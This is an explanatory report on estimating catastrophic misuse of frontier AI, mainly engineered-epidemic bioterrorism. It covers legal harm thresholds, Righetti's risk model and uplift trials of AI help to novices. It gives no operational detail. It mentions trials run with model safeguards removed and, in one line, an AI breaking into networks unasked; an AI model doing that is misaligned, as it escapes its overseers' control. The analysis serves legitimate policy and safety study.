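# Estimating the Risk of Catastrophic Misuse of Frontier AI, and How Provider Monitoring Changes It

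## What is being estimated

Frontier AI models, such as OpenAI's GPT series and Anthropic's Claude, are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. People use them to write software, explain scientific literature and, increasingly, carry out long tasks with little supervision. The same abilities could help someone who wants to kill a large number of people or do very large economic damage. Catastrophic misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system by people for either purpose.

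Attacks on that scale are too rare for a yearly rate to be calculated from past cases, so estimators build the risk up from parts. They estimate how many people might try, how likely each is to succeed and how much harm a success would cause, and then how AI changes each part. The risk also depends heavily on who runs the model. A provider, meaning a company that runs a model on its own servers, can see what users do, block answers and close accounts. Nobody has this control over an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run.

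### Misuse, accidents and AI acting on its own

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) defines misuse risks as those in which an AI system assists a human actor in causing harm. Whether a case counts as misuse depends on the person's intention. A student who follows a chatbot's bad advice and infects a colleague by mistake has had an accident. A model that breaks into a computer network without being asked to has acted on its own, which AI companies usually classify as "loss of control". A criminal who gives a model a list of targets and leaves it to attack them has misused it, even if he did little of the work himself.

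Companies assess these cases separately. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has one threat model for AI systems that sabotage an organisation from within and another for individuals or small groups who use AI to obtain chemical or biological weapons. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company meets its legal duties, lists loss of control separately from cyberattacks and weapons.

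California's SB 53 (2025) mixes misuse with other risks. Under the law, a catastrophic risk can arise in three ways: a model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; it commits a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or it evades the control of its developer or user. Only the first is clearly about misuse. On a literal reading, a hacker who directs a model step by step through a catastrophic cyberattack falls outside all three, because a human was supervising. Estimates of cyber misuse therefore include attacks that the statute leaves out.

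### How large a loss counts

There is no agreed threshold for how large a loss must be to count as a catastrophe. The lowest thresholds in use are in two laws, SB 53 and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on January 1, 2027. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, sets a much higher threshold for what OpenAI calls "severe harm".

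| Source of the bar | People | Money |
|---|---|---|
| State of California, SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries from one incident | More than $1 billion in property damage or loss from one incident |
| New York State Senate, RAISE Act as amended | The same | The same, with falls in share value left out |
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* | Death or grave injury of thousands | Hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage |

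Surveys in which experts forecast human-caused epidemics have used an even higher threshold of 100,000 deaths. An attack that killed 200 people would count as a catastrophe under both state laws but fall below both OpenAI's threshold for severe harm and the one used in these surveys. Forecasts that seem to contradict each other may therefore concern events of different sizes.

The legal figures were negotiated and have changed over time. The New York State Senate's first version of the act (2025) required 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, and a California State Assembly analysis of an earlier draft of SB 53 gives more than 100. New York's legislators later repealed their first version and adopted California's definition almost word for word. They also dropped a clause on misuse, under which harm done by another person counted against a developer only if the developer's activities were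 a substantial factor, the person's conduct was foreseeable and the developer could reasonably have prevented it. The test is now whether the model "materially contributed" to the harm.

Whether harm meets the threshold also depends on what counts as a "single incident". A fraud campaign that takes $10,000 from each of 200,000 victims costs them $2 billion, but it may still fall below the threshold if a court treats each theft as a separate incident.

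OpenAI's dollar figure, "hundreds of billions", is somewhat open to interpretation. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report for the AI policy research group GovAI, reads it as $100 billion, which is the lowest amount the phrase could mean and arguably slightly too low. OpenAI also uses two different thresholds. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, it uses 50 fatalities or $1 billion for legal compliance and reserves the right to define catastrophic risk differently elsewhere. Anthropic gives no number and uses the term in its plain meaning, with existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems as examples.

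### Attempts, success and loss

Anterola and colleagues start from a multiplication, which in plain words is:

expected annual harm = attempts per year × probability of success × loss per success

They apply it to each route of attack and add up the results. The harm due to AI is the total with AI minus the total without it.

Suppose ten people a year attempt a certain attack, each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, and a success kills 50,000 people. The expected annual harm is 10 × 0.001 × 50,000 = 500 deaths, but in about ninety-nine years out of a hundred the attack kills nobody, and in the remaining year it kills 50,000.

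Now suppose an AI model without safeguards is released. Attempts rise to fifteen, because some people who would have given up at the planning stage carry on, and the chance of success doubles. The figure becomes 15 × 0.002 × 50,000 = 1,500 deaths, of which AI accounts for 1,000. The extra attempts alone would have added 250 deaths, and the higher chance of success alone would have added 500. The other 250 occur only when both change, so an experiment that measures only success rates can miss part of the effect. AI might also raise the loss per success, for instance by helping an expert design a worse weapon.

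A provider can reduce the first two factors, the number of attempts and the chance of success. Some people will not try if they expect the company to notice, and those who do try get less help if the model refuses or the company closes their account. Stopping an attempt, whether by blocking an answer, closing an account or alerting authorities who then act, is usually called interdiction. Suppose provider monitoring, the automated and human review of use, reduces attempts to twelve and the chance of success to 1.2 in a thousand. Expected harm is then 720 deaths a year, and AI's share falls from 1,000 to 220. A provider has little control over the third factor, because once a disease is spreading, the number of deaths depends on the pathogen and on how well doctors and public-health agencies respond.

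The size of an event and its expected loss are easy to confuse. OpenAI's definition of severe harm describes an outcome, but Righetti compares it with an expected loss per year, which is a much more demanding test. A model that adds a 1% annual chance of a $100 billion disaster adds $1 billion to the expected annual loss. To add $100 billion, it would have to be a hundred times as dangerous.

### Threat models and uplift

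The factors in the formula need a story behind them, and a threat model supplies it: an explicit account of who attacks, by what steps and with what result, to which an estimator can attach probabilities. Righetti considers individuals or very small groups who engineer a virus to start an epidemic. He splits their path into six quantities:

- the number of people at each level of training;
- the share of them who could make the virus in a laboratory;
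- the share whom something would still catch or stop;
- the share who would try in a given year;
- the chance that an attack takes off into an epidemic;
- the number of deaths if it does.

The first three give the number of capable actors, meaning people who could carry out the attack if they tried, whether or not they want to. Separating ability from intention is useful because a laboratory trial can measure ability, while intention has to be estimated from the history of terrorism and crime.

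If an attacker must complete every step, the chance of overall success is the product of the chances at each step. Four steps at 50% each give about 6%. If AI makes one of them certain, the overall chance doubles to 12.5%, but the attacker can still fail at the other three. Help with a step that was already easy barely changes the overall chance. Alternatives raise the chance of completing a step, so an attacker with two independent methods, each with a 50% chance of working, has a 75% chance of getting past it.

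Uplift is the increase in a person's chance of success, or in speed or scale, that comes from using an AI system rather than other available tools. If 5 novices in 100 complete a task with a search engine and 15 in 100 complete it with a model, the uplift is ten percentage points, or a factor of three. A novice here is someone without specialist training in the field of the attack, such as a science graduate who has never worked in a virology laboratory. Such a person mostly lacks tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and that is hard to convey in writing. Whether a model can supply it is one of the main disputes about biological risk.

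The answer also depends on what "other available tools" includes. OpenAI compares its models with the tools of 2021, before capable chatbots were in general use. The same model would show less uplift if it were compared with today's tools, which include rival models. California's SB 53 exempts information only if it is publicly accessible in a similar form from a source "other than a foundation model" (a broadly trained, general-purpose model), so a developer cannot excuse an answer on the ground that a competitor's chatbot would have given it too.

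### Reading a 90% interval

Estimators seldom know any of these quantities well, so they give ranges. A 90% interval is a range that the estimator thinks has a 90% chance of containing the true value. For example, an estimator might put the chance of success at one in a thousand, with a 90% interval from one in ten thousand to one in a hundred. This means they see a 5% chance that the true value is below one in ten thousand and a 5% chance that it is above one in a hundred. The interval is a judgement, unlike the margin of error in an opinion poll, which is calculated from the sample size.

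Multiplying the factors increases the uncertainty. Righetti combines them using a common method, Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws a value for each factor from its range, multiplies the values, repeats this many times and reports the spread of the results. Suppose each of the three factors in the invented case could be ten times too high or too low. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the central estimate of 500 deaths a year has a 90% interval of about 9 to 27,000.

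The average of that distribution is roughly 9,500 deaths, nineteen times the central figure of 500. Expected harm is an average, so the tail, meaning the rare outcomes with the largest losses, can account for most of it.

### Why biology and cyber dominate

Anterola and colleagues treat three areas that the main frontier companies track, two of which, biological and cyber, are forms of misuse. Biological misuse is a concern because the losses could be so large. A pathogen that passes from person to person multiplies after release, so even a small group with limited means could in principle cause enormous harm. Cyberattacks are a concern because they already happen constantly and need no laboratory, and a model can carry out many of the steps itself, so AI could raise the number of attempts very quickly. A chemical agent does not reproduce, so its harm depends on how much of it an attacker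 can make and spread. A chemical attack could easily exceed the 50-casualty threshold in state law but would be unlikely to kill 100,000 people. OpenAI builds safeguards against both chemical and biological threats but gives priority to biological tests because the potential harm is more severe. Nuclear weapons could be as destructive as biological ones, but OpenAI notes in its *Frontier Governance Framework* that the obstacles include classified knowledge and fissile material, and a chatbot cannot supply fissile material.

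### Marginal and absolute risk

A risk estimate can cover one company's models or every company's, and Anthropic distinguishes the two. It defines marginal risk as the risk its systems add beyond that from other developers' systems. Absolute risk is the risk the whole industry would pose if every developer had similar models and practices. Other writers use "absolute risk" for the total risk from all comparable models as they actually are.

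The two can differ greatly. In the invented case, where unguarded AI adds 1,000 expected deaths a year, suppose that five companies offer equally capable models. If one withdraws, would-be attackers move to the other four and the total hardly falls, so each company can truthfully say that its marginal risk is close to zero. Yet if all five withdrew, all 1,000 expected deaths would be avoided. If four of them instead install safeguards that work, attackers move to the fifth, and its marginal risk rises to nearly 1,000 expected deaths a year even though its model has not changed.

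Marginal risk is the right quantity for a company asking what its own release will change, but it is a poor guide for a legislator, because a series of releases that each add almost no marginal risk can together leave the public in serious danger. Anterola and colleagues quote two companies that recognise this problem. Anthropic describes safety as "a collective action problem", and Google DeepMind says its measures protect society only if all relevant organisations do much the same. Anterola and colleagues add that when one company adopts weaker conditions, the others come under commercial pressure to match it. They propose a common minimum threshold that outsiders can audit, with every company free to be stricter.

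## How many people could carry out an attack

Righetti's six-part model covers lone attackers, defined as one person or a group of up to five who take no orders from a terrorist organisation or a state. He defines an epidemic as an outbreak of a disease that spreads between people and kills more than 10,000 within three years. The model excludes larger groups, states, and agents such as anthrax that do not spread between people, so he suggests reading its result as a lower bound on the biological risk from AI.

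He sorts potential attackers into people with a PhD in laboratory biology, people with a bachelor's degree in a STEM field, and everyone else. He assigns each group its own chance of success and rate of attempts, because a few experts could pose as much risk as a very large number of amateurs.

### Training and money

American universities award about 2,600 relevant biology PhDs and 435,000 science degrees a year. To get from one year's graduates to a population, Righetti multiplies by the number of graduating years still of working age. He trims that number from 45 to 16 for the PhDs and 25 for the science graduates, since fewer people studied these subjects in the past and laboratory skills go out of date. He then keeps the 60% who could pay for the equipment and multiplies by 3.5 to go from the United States to the world:

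2,600 × 16 × 0.6 × 3.5 ≈ 87,000 biology PhDs

435,000 × 25 × 0.6 × 3.5 ≈ 23 million science graduates

After comparing his figures with private estimates, he settles on 150,000 PhDs, 20 million science graduates and 200 million others. These are among the most certain numbers in the model. Even the least certain of the three, the number of PhDs, has a 90% interval of only 40,000 to 400,000.

Experts put the cost of the equipment at between $10,000 and $100,000, and his best guess is about $30,000. The range is wide mainly because nobody is sure how much of the equipment a buyer could lease or find second-hand. From figures on personal wealth, he estimates that about three-quarters of Americans could find $10,000 and about half could find $100,000. He then adjusts for terrorists tending to be younger and poorer than average. Money therefore rules out fewer people than lack of skill does. Even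 if the equipment were free, the number of PhDs and science graduates who could carry out an attack would rise by only two-thirds.

Money does not make up for missing skill. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo underground in 1995, spent roughly $60 million in today's money on weapons of mass destruction, but its biological programme failed.

### Making the virus

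The next number is the share of each group who could build a known virus, about as complex as influenza, if they had a working laboratory and no interference from police. The experts Righetti interviewed disagreed strongly. Some thought that even someone with a biology PhD would struggle with an unfamiliar virus, while others thought that most novices could manage with online courses. Much of the disagreement is about tacit knowledge. Those who think the work is hard describe new students who need months to carry out a procedure even with a supervisor present. Others reply that many accounts of tacit knowledge date from the 1980s and 1990s, and that kits and simpler methods have since replaced some of the manual work. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity*, a 2014 paper, lists the danger from home biologists among the field's "myths".

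When Righetti wrote, he knew of no public trial that had tested novices in a laboratory. He relied on expert opinion, including a survey of 46 specialists and 22 superforecasters (people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments), and on a rough calculation based on error rates in other technical work, such as surgery.

| Evidence on laboratory success | Biology PhDs or similar | Science graduates or novices |
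|---|---|---|
| Panel of 12 experts, 2024 | 55–75% | 0–5% |
| Survey of specialists and superforecasters | About 11% | About 1% |
| Error rates in other technical work | About 13% | About 0.02% |
| Value chosen by Righetti, with 90% interval | 20% (5–50%) | 1% (0.1–4%) |

For everyone else he uses 0.05% in his detailed table and 0.1% in his summary.

A novice's chances also depend on how long they keep trying. Righetti estimates that half the remaining people drop out each time the length of the project doubles. The estimate draws on past terrorist plots and the survey, and Righetti checked it against how quickly people abandon diets and New Year's resolutions. Of a hundred would-be attackers who put in a month, about 32 would still be working after three months, 16 after six and 8 after a year. The survey's median chance of success for a science graduate rises from 0.8% after three months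 to 3.5% after six and 7% after twelve. Most of the successes therefore come from the few who last a year or more. An AI model that helped only those people would change little, because they are so rare, but one that let people make a year's progress in three months would help many who now give up.

### Avoiding discovery

Someone who can build a virus in a good laboratory may still fail outside one. An attacker has to get materials from suppliers who may screen orders, set up a clean workspace, avoid detection and release the virus. Righetti calls the share of such people who would manage all of this the operational success rate.

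In this row of Righetti's summary table, the figures of 67% for PhDs and 33% for the other groups are success rates, although the table labels them as the share who "would still be caught or stopped". In his detailed section, 22,000 of the 33,000 PhDs who could succeed in the laboratory could carry out an attack (67%). Righetti also argues there that PhDs should do better than the other groups because they have ordinary professional reasons for buying laboratory supplies.

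The rate for the other two groups is less certain because it is 33% in the summary, 26% in the detailed tables and 50% in the accompanying text.

The evidence on how often attackers would succeed is indirect. One database of attempts by terrorists to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons lists 581 cases, of which 263 succeeded. Among individuals who sought biological agents, 10 of 48 (21%) succeeded. Righetti bases a lower bound on plots against American presidents since the Second World War, of which 2 in 32 injured the target, and an upper bound on a study of 23 sophisticated robberies, of which 18 succeeded. Lone attackers are often careless, and in one study about a quarter of them revealed specific plans to someone else. However, officials who shut down an illegal biology laboratory in Reedley, California, found it through a breach of building rules and hadn't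 known it was a biology laboratory.

He sets the novices' rate somewhat higher than these comparisons suggest, because anyone who has already finished the laboratory work is probably unusually able or determined.

### Who would try

Nobody is known to have caused an epidemic on purpose, so the rate of attempts has to be estimated from similar attacks. Three cases are discussed most. In 1984, followers of the guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh put salmonella on restaurant salad bars in Oregon, hoping to keep voters away from a local election. About 750 people fell ill and nobody died. Aum Shinrikyo wanted to kill on a very large scale. It tried several biological agents in the early 1990s, failed with them and turned to sarin. Some experts think it might have pursued viruses if modern biology had been easier to use at the time. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five Americans, and the FBI's suspect,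 Bruce Ivins, was an anthrax researcher.

None of these cases fits the model, because the Rajneeshees and Aum were organisations and the anthrax in the Ivins case could not have started an epidemic. The Ivins case supports one of Righetti's assumptions, that specialists are more likely than other people to think of a biological attack, but it is only one case.

Righetti therefore looks for people in the records who might have chosen an epidemic virus if they could have made one. A database of terrorist cases lists 13 people who pursued biological agents between 1993 and 2024, about half of whom had a science degree. Rose Hadshar, a researcher who compiled case studies for the model, judged that about two science graduates might plausibly have switched to an epidemic agent. From this, Righetti estimates 0.01 attempts a year per million science graduates. He gets 0.1 from a comparison with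 plots against American presidents. The survey produced much higher answers, some of which he considers unreasonable. He settles on 0.03 per million for science graduates (with an interval from 0.003 to 0.3), 0.3 per million for biology PhDs (0.03 to 3) and 0.01 per million for everyone else.

Applying these rates to whole groups is one way to test them. At 0.03 attempts per million people a year, 20 million science graduates would make 0.6 attempts a year, or 18 in thirty years, where an attempt means at least a month's work towards a viral weapon. Hadshar found two possible cases. The 0.01 rate also has a problem, because it spreads those two cases over 200 million person-years, which covers only about 7 million people for thirty years. Spreading them over all 20 million science graduates for the same period gives a rate of 0.003, at the very bottom of the interval.

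However, the records could easily be missing attempts. Police may stop a plot and never announce it, and someone who gives up after six weeks leaves no trace. Public sources list about eight American incidents this century that involved the poison ricin, or 0.3 a year. Some specialists told Righetti that more than ten people a year actually had such intentions, over thirty times as many. If viral plots are under-recorded to the same degree, 18 attempts in thirty years is possible. Government agencies with access to closed cases could narrow this range, but outside researchers probably cannot.

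### From a release to an epidemic

A virus that someone has built and released may still infect only a few people. Righetti gives a 40% chance that at least one known design could start an epidemic today, a 50% chance that the attacker picks such a design, and an 80% chance that it then spreads. The product is 16%, which he rounds up to 20%, with an interval from 10% to 40%.

This is the hardest number for a reader to check, because he relies largely on private conversations with experts and leaves out details that might help an attacker. He gives the survey answers little weight because respondents were split on whether a suitable design exists.

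### What the model gives

With these values, Righetti's simulation gives 89,000 capable actors worldwide today, with a 90% interval from 23,000 to 405,000. It gives an annual probability of 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) for an epidemic caused by a lone attacker, or about one every 670 years.

He then supposes that AI models pass two tests. In the first, a randomised trial finds that AI enables ten more science graduates in every hundred to synthesise a virus within three months, which raises the laboratory success rate from 1% to 11%. In the second, science graduates use AI to write attack plans that a panel of judges appointed by the national security community rates as satisfactory (7 out of 9). In a 2023 study, teams that had only the internet scored 3.5. With no safeguards yet in place, the number of capable actors rises to 981,000 (206,000 to 4.87 million) and the annual probability of an attack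 to 1.05% (0.15% to 12.75%). The probability rises less steeply than the number of people because most of the newly capable people belong to groups that rarely want to carry out such an attack.

Multiplying the central values in his summary table by hand shows where the risk comes from.

| | Biology PhDs | Science graduates | Everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People with the means | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million | |
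| Laboratory success, today → with AI | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% | |
| Operational success | 67% | 33% | 33% | |
| Attempts a year per million people, today → with AI | 0.3 → 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 | |
| Release becomes an epidemic | 20% | 20% | 20% | |
| Annual probability, today | 0.12% | 0.04% | 0.01% | 0.17% |
| Annual probability, with AI | 0.24% | 0.87% | 0.26% | 1.4% |

Biology PhDs account for about 70% of the risk today. With AI, the risk they pose doubles, but their share of the total falls to about 18%, while science graduates account for 63%. A defence that concentrates on professional laboratories would therefore address most of today's risk but little of the risk with AI.

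The totals, 0.17% and 1.4%, differ from the simulation's medians, 0.15% and 1.05%. A median need not equal the product of the central values, especially when some of those values are high in their ranges. For example, the 1% for science graduates in the laboratory has an interval from 0.1% to 4%, whose midpoint on a logarithmic scale is about 0.6%. The totals also depend on the operational rate, falling to 0.16% and 1.1% with the 26% given in the detailed tables and rising to 0.20% and 2.0% with the 50% given in the text.

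The two tests account for only part of the increase in the total from 0.17% to 1.4%. If only science graduates' laboratory success changed, the total would rise to 0.57%. Righetti also assumes that AI would double the success of PhDs and raise everyone else's tenfold, which brings the total to 0.81%. The remaining increase comes from his assumption that people without a PhD become twice as likely to try. Help with planning does not visibly raise the total, because he leaves operational success unchanged. He reasons that better plans roughly offset the lower average ability of the people who now get that far.

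The ten-point gain may also be too high. It describes people who take part in a three-month trial, and he estimates that only about a third of those who start work on a weapon would last three months. If only they benefited, the average gain for the whole group would be about three points, and the science graduates' part of the risk would drop from 0.87% to about 0.3%. AI might offset some of that drop by keeping discouraged people going.

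Six specialists and five superforecasters reviewed the model in March and April 2025 and gave their own estimates. Their medians were lower than the model's, at 0.1% a year today (0.01% to 1%) and 0.6% with AI (0.1% to 3.3%). The six specialists were especially doubtful about the number of capable people. Their median estimate rises from 75,000 to 350,000 with AI, compared with the model's 981,000. The reviewers' estimates are weaker support for the model than they seem, because the reviewers had read a draft with Righetti's reasoning before they answered. The medians also don't show how much the reviewers disagreed. On several inputs, one reviewer's whole 90% interval lay above another's.

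Many of these doubts apply equally to both probabilities. If the true rate of attempts in every group is a tenth of what Righetti assumes, both probabilities fall to a tenth and AI still multiplies the risk by about seven. The chance that a release becomes an epidemic doesn't change this ratio either. An estimator can therefore be more confident about the ratio than about either probability.

### A few experts or many amateurs

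Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, ask a more general version of the same question: whether the danger lies with a handful of powerful actors or with a large number of weak ones. Their model is a chain of N steps from intent to a biological event, and the actor must get through every one. Power, meaning skill and resources together, follows a power law, so weak actors vastly outnumber strong ones. The chance of passing a step follows an S-shaped curve: it is close to zero for the weak, rises steeply in the middle and levels off near certainty for the strong. If n actors have a certain level of power and each passes any one step with probability p, the expected number of successes at that level is

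n × p^N

Suppose 10,000 amateurs each have a 20% chance of completing each step of an attack, and ten professionals each have a 90% chance. If the attack takes eight steps, the expected number of successes is 0.03 among the amateurs and 4.3 among the professionals. If it takes four steps, the expected numbers are 16 and 6.6.

*Who Should We Fear More* reports this pattern. When an attack requires many steps, the likely culprit is a powerful actor, even though weak actors are far more numerous. As the number of steps falls, weak actors can quickly become the more likely culprits. A technology that makes a step almost certain to succeed has the same effect as removing it. Righetti's shift from PhDs to science graduates follows the same logic. However, his model covers groups of at most five people and omits the states and large organisations at the top of Sandberg and Nelson's scale, so it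 cannot show whether novices with AI would become more dangerous than governments.

Sandberg and Nelson find that when the steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one does most to limit what actors can achieve. Montague (2023) builds his case on this point in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*. He thinks that finding out whether a new agent will spread in the real world is tens of thousands, or even tens of millions, of times harder than the steps before it. How a disease spreads depends mostly on the people it infects and how they behave, and very little on the agent, so nobody can predict it from a genetic sequence. The designer has to test the agent under realistic conditions, which takes a large and well-funded programme. In his view, a more intelligent AI would not help, because the missing information is not in the data it could study. He concludes that lone attackers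 and poorly resourced groups cannot produce a catastrophic agent.

Montague presents this as a correction to Sandberg and Nelson, whom he reads as placing most of the danger with the many weak actors, but they do so only for short chains. His figures for the difficulty come from theoretical argument because measurements are lacking. The argument is also much stronger for new agents than for known ones, because a virus that has already caused epidemics is known to spread. Montague can reply that doctors would have a head start against a known disease, perhaps including a vaccine.

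In Righetti's model, this dispute is about the 20% chance that a release becomes an epidemic. If the right figure for people with few resources were 1%, the 1.4% annual probability with AI would fall to 0.07%, with no change in the number of capable actors.

### Motive, ability and group size

Multiplying the factors assumes that they are independent of each other within each group. Righetti makes one exception by raising the chance of operational success for people who have already succeeded in the laboratory. A correlation between ability and intent could matter more. If science graduates who want to start an epidemic are unusually determined, and 5% of them could make a virus instead of 1%, their part of today's risk rises from 0.04% to 0.2% and exceeds that of the PhDs. But research on lone attackers finds that many are incompetent. If people who want to kill at random also tend to have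 poor judgement and disorganised lives, the model overstates the risk.

Ability may also affect motive. Someone who expects to spend a year on a weapon with a 1% chance of success has little reason to begin, but might try if the work took three months and the chance were 20%. Righetti varied the rates of attempts and success together in his simulations and found that they reinforce each other. The hand calculation also shows this. If the laboratory success rate of science graduates rises from 1% to 10%, they contribute a risk of 0.4% a year. If it stays at 1% but their rate of attempts rises to one per million, they contribute 1.3%. If both rates rise to these levels, they contribute 13%.

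His assumption that the rate of attempts doubles is not based on any measurement. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, attributes the rarity of bioterrorism mostly to technological limits and holds that large numbers of people and groups would want to cause a catastrophe if the means were widely available. If that is right, doubling is far too low an estimate. The behaviour of al-Qaeda and the Islamic State is evidence against this view. Both directed their scientists towards chemical weapons and anthrax, which do not spread from person to person and so are less likely to kill the groups' own supporters, and COVID-19 does not seem to have increased either group's interest in biological weapons. A lone attacker may have fewer supporters to worry about, however. Historical rates cannot show which view is right, because as long as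 the work is difficult, attempts will be very rare whether few people want to carry out an attack or many want to but cannot.

AI could also change how many people an attack needs. In the database of 581 attempts to obtain unconventional weapons, individuals succeeded 26% of the time and everyone else about 48%, which suggests that colleagues help. But colleagues also make discovery more likely. One study found that an average of 1,900 days passed between lone attackers' first preparations and their arrest, compared with 370 days for groups. An AI model that supplied the missing expertise could give one person some of the competence of a team without adding anyone who might reveal the plot. Righetti's model has no separate term for this effect. It also excludes any new organisation like Aum Shinrikyo, which had the money, the members and the wish to kill on a large scale, but mainly lacked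 the skill.

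## What uplift trials have found

Righetti had no public laboratory trial of novices to draw on, but *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) has since reported one with 153 people. (An LLM, or large language model, is the AI behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT.) Other researchers have tested desk work. So far, AI has helped novices a lot with biology questions, somewhat less with written plans and, as far as anyone has measured, only a little with laboratory work.

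### How a trial works

An uplift trial gives the same task to two groups of people, one with access to AI and the internet and the other with access to only the internet. The organisers assign people to the groups at random, because people who chose to use AI might be more able or more interested than those who didn't. Random assignment tends to even out such differences in large groups, but it may not in groups of ten.

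Organisers cannot ask volunteers to make a dangerous pathogen, so they use a proxy, a harmless task that needs similar skills. Ideally, the graders do not know which group produced the work. The participants always know whether they have a chatbot, which may affect how hard they try.

Trial organisers who want to know what a model can do have to remove its safeguards. Otherwise a poor result could mean either that the model knew too little or that it refused to help. If it refused, someone who got past the safeguards, or who used an open-weight model, would get more help than the trial suggests.

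The tasks vary between trials. In planning trials, participants write a plan and experts grade it. In computer-based trials, they solve biology problems that mostly have a known answer. In laboratory trials, they handle real cells, which die if someone makes a mistake. Laboratory trials come closest to what an attacker would have to do, but they are expensive and slow, so very few have been run.

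### Written plans

Two well-known planning trials appeared in 2024, both using models that are now obsolete. Mouton, Lucas and Guest, of the research organisation RAND, asked teams to plan a biological attack and found no significant difference between teams with a chatbot and teams with only the internet. The models often refused to help. OpenAI tested a version of GPT-4 with fewer safeguards on 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students. The model raised the accuracy of the biologists' answers by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant.

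Anthropic later gave participants two days to draft a comprehensive plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had the internet, and the test group also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Staff at the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. The control group scored 25%, while people with Claude Opus 4, a model released in May 2025, scored 63%, or 2.53 times as much. People with the weaker models Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 scored 1.70 and 1.53 times as much as the control group, respectively.

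The trial was small, with eight to ten people in each group, according to Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025). That document compares seven AI companies and lists no such trial for the other six, although OpenAI had published its GPT-4 trial in 2024.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* gives 2.8 times as the threshold for ASL-3, the company's stricter set of safeguards. The score of 63% fell just short of the 70% needed to meet that threshold, a gap within the margin of 13 points that Anthropic puts on either side of the result. Some accounts of the trial mention a threshold of 5 times instead. No result could have reached that as a ratio of scores, because the control group scored 25% and a perfect plan would score 4 times that.

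Anthropic applied the ASL-3 safeguards to Opus 4 anyway. It called this a precaution, because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training develop such weapons.

Every participant's plan contained critical failures. An attacker has to complete every step, so a plan that is 63% right may be no more likely to work than one that is 25% right. The ratio of 2.53 therefore compares the quality of the plans, not the chance of a successful attack. The better plan might still be more dangerous, because its author would have fewer mistakes left to find.

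### Biology on a computer

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested 57 novices on eight sets of computer-based ("in silico") biology problems. The novices with AI could use several models from the first half of 2025 and compare the models' answers. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

Zhang and colleagues report that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). This figure is a ratio of odds, where odds are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. The share of right answers rose from about 5% to just over 17%, making it roughly 3.4 times as high.

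| Average score | Novices, internet only | Novices with AI | Experts, internet only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5% | 28% | 22% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10% | 41% | 31% |
| Coding task on DNA fragments | 17% | 78% | |
| Long virology design task | 58% | 53% | |

Novices with AI did better than experts on three of the four problem sets for which Zhang and colleagues had expert scores. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and no AI, so the comparison doesn't show how novices with AI would do against experts who also had it.

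The long virology task was the only one of the eight on which AI did not raise scores. Everyone working on it received the published paper that described the central method, so the people without AI already had the most useful source. The models did not have the paper and had to look for it. AI might likewise help an attacker less at a step where the key document is easy to find.

The study has several weaknesses as a trial. Ten people without a scientific background did the written and multiple-choice problems, each alternating between working with and without AI in a fixed order. Only the 47 people who did the coding and design tasks were randomly assigned. The models' safeguards stayed on, although about nine in ten AI users gave no sign of trouble with them.

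On most of the problem sets, the best model working alone did better than novices who had AI. The novices sometimes failed to get the model's best answer, or got it and rejected it. Novices with AI beat the models on *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of very hard academic questions, but a few participants had found some of those questions online, which makes this result less convincing.

AI users were also overconfident. When they said they were 100% confident, they were right about 45% of the time, compared with about 35% for people without AI. This matters for someone working alone on a weapon, who has no answer key and may not discover a mistake until months later. The system card for Claude Opus 4, the safety document Anthropic published with the model, describes a related problem. On unusual biology questions, the model averaged 0.45, but picking its best answer from 30 attempts at each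 question raised the score to 0.81. An attacker could not pick the best answers without already knowing which were right.

### The laboratory trial

Hong and colleagues recruited people in the Boston area who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. After the participants took a four-hour course on using AI, an independent statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. The trial ran for eight weeks in summer 2025 and offered 39 four-hour sessions, a total of 156 hours, or about four weeks of full-time work.

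The participants attempted five tasks modelled on reverse genetics, the procedure for making a virus from its genetic sequence. They had to measure small volumes of liquid, grow human cells, assemble DNA, produce a harmless virus and measure a quantity of RNA. The main outcome was success at all three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

Staff told the participants what to achieve, and participants had to find a method and choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they liked but couldn't ask anyone for help. The AI group could use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without the separate filters that companies use to block dangerous answers. Companies also train the models themselves to refuse some requests, and turning off the filters doesn't undo that training, but the models should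 be less likely to refuse harmless tasks like these.

Active Site, which ran the trial, is not an AI developer. It registered the main comparison in advance, and the staff who assessed samples did not know which group had produced them. The Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry body, paid for part of the work, and several AI companies advised on the design, but funders had no authority over it.

Five of the 76 internet users completed the core sequence, compared with four of the 77 AI users. Hong and colleagues report results for the individual tasks as percentages, differences and ratios, and the counts below are calculated from those.

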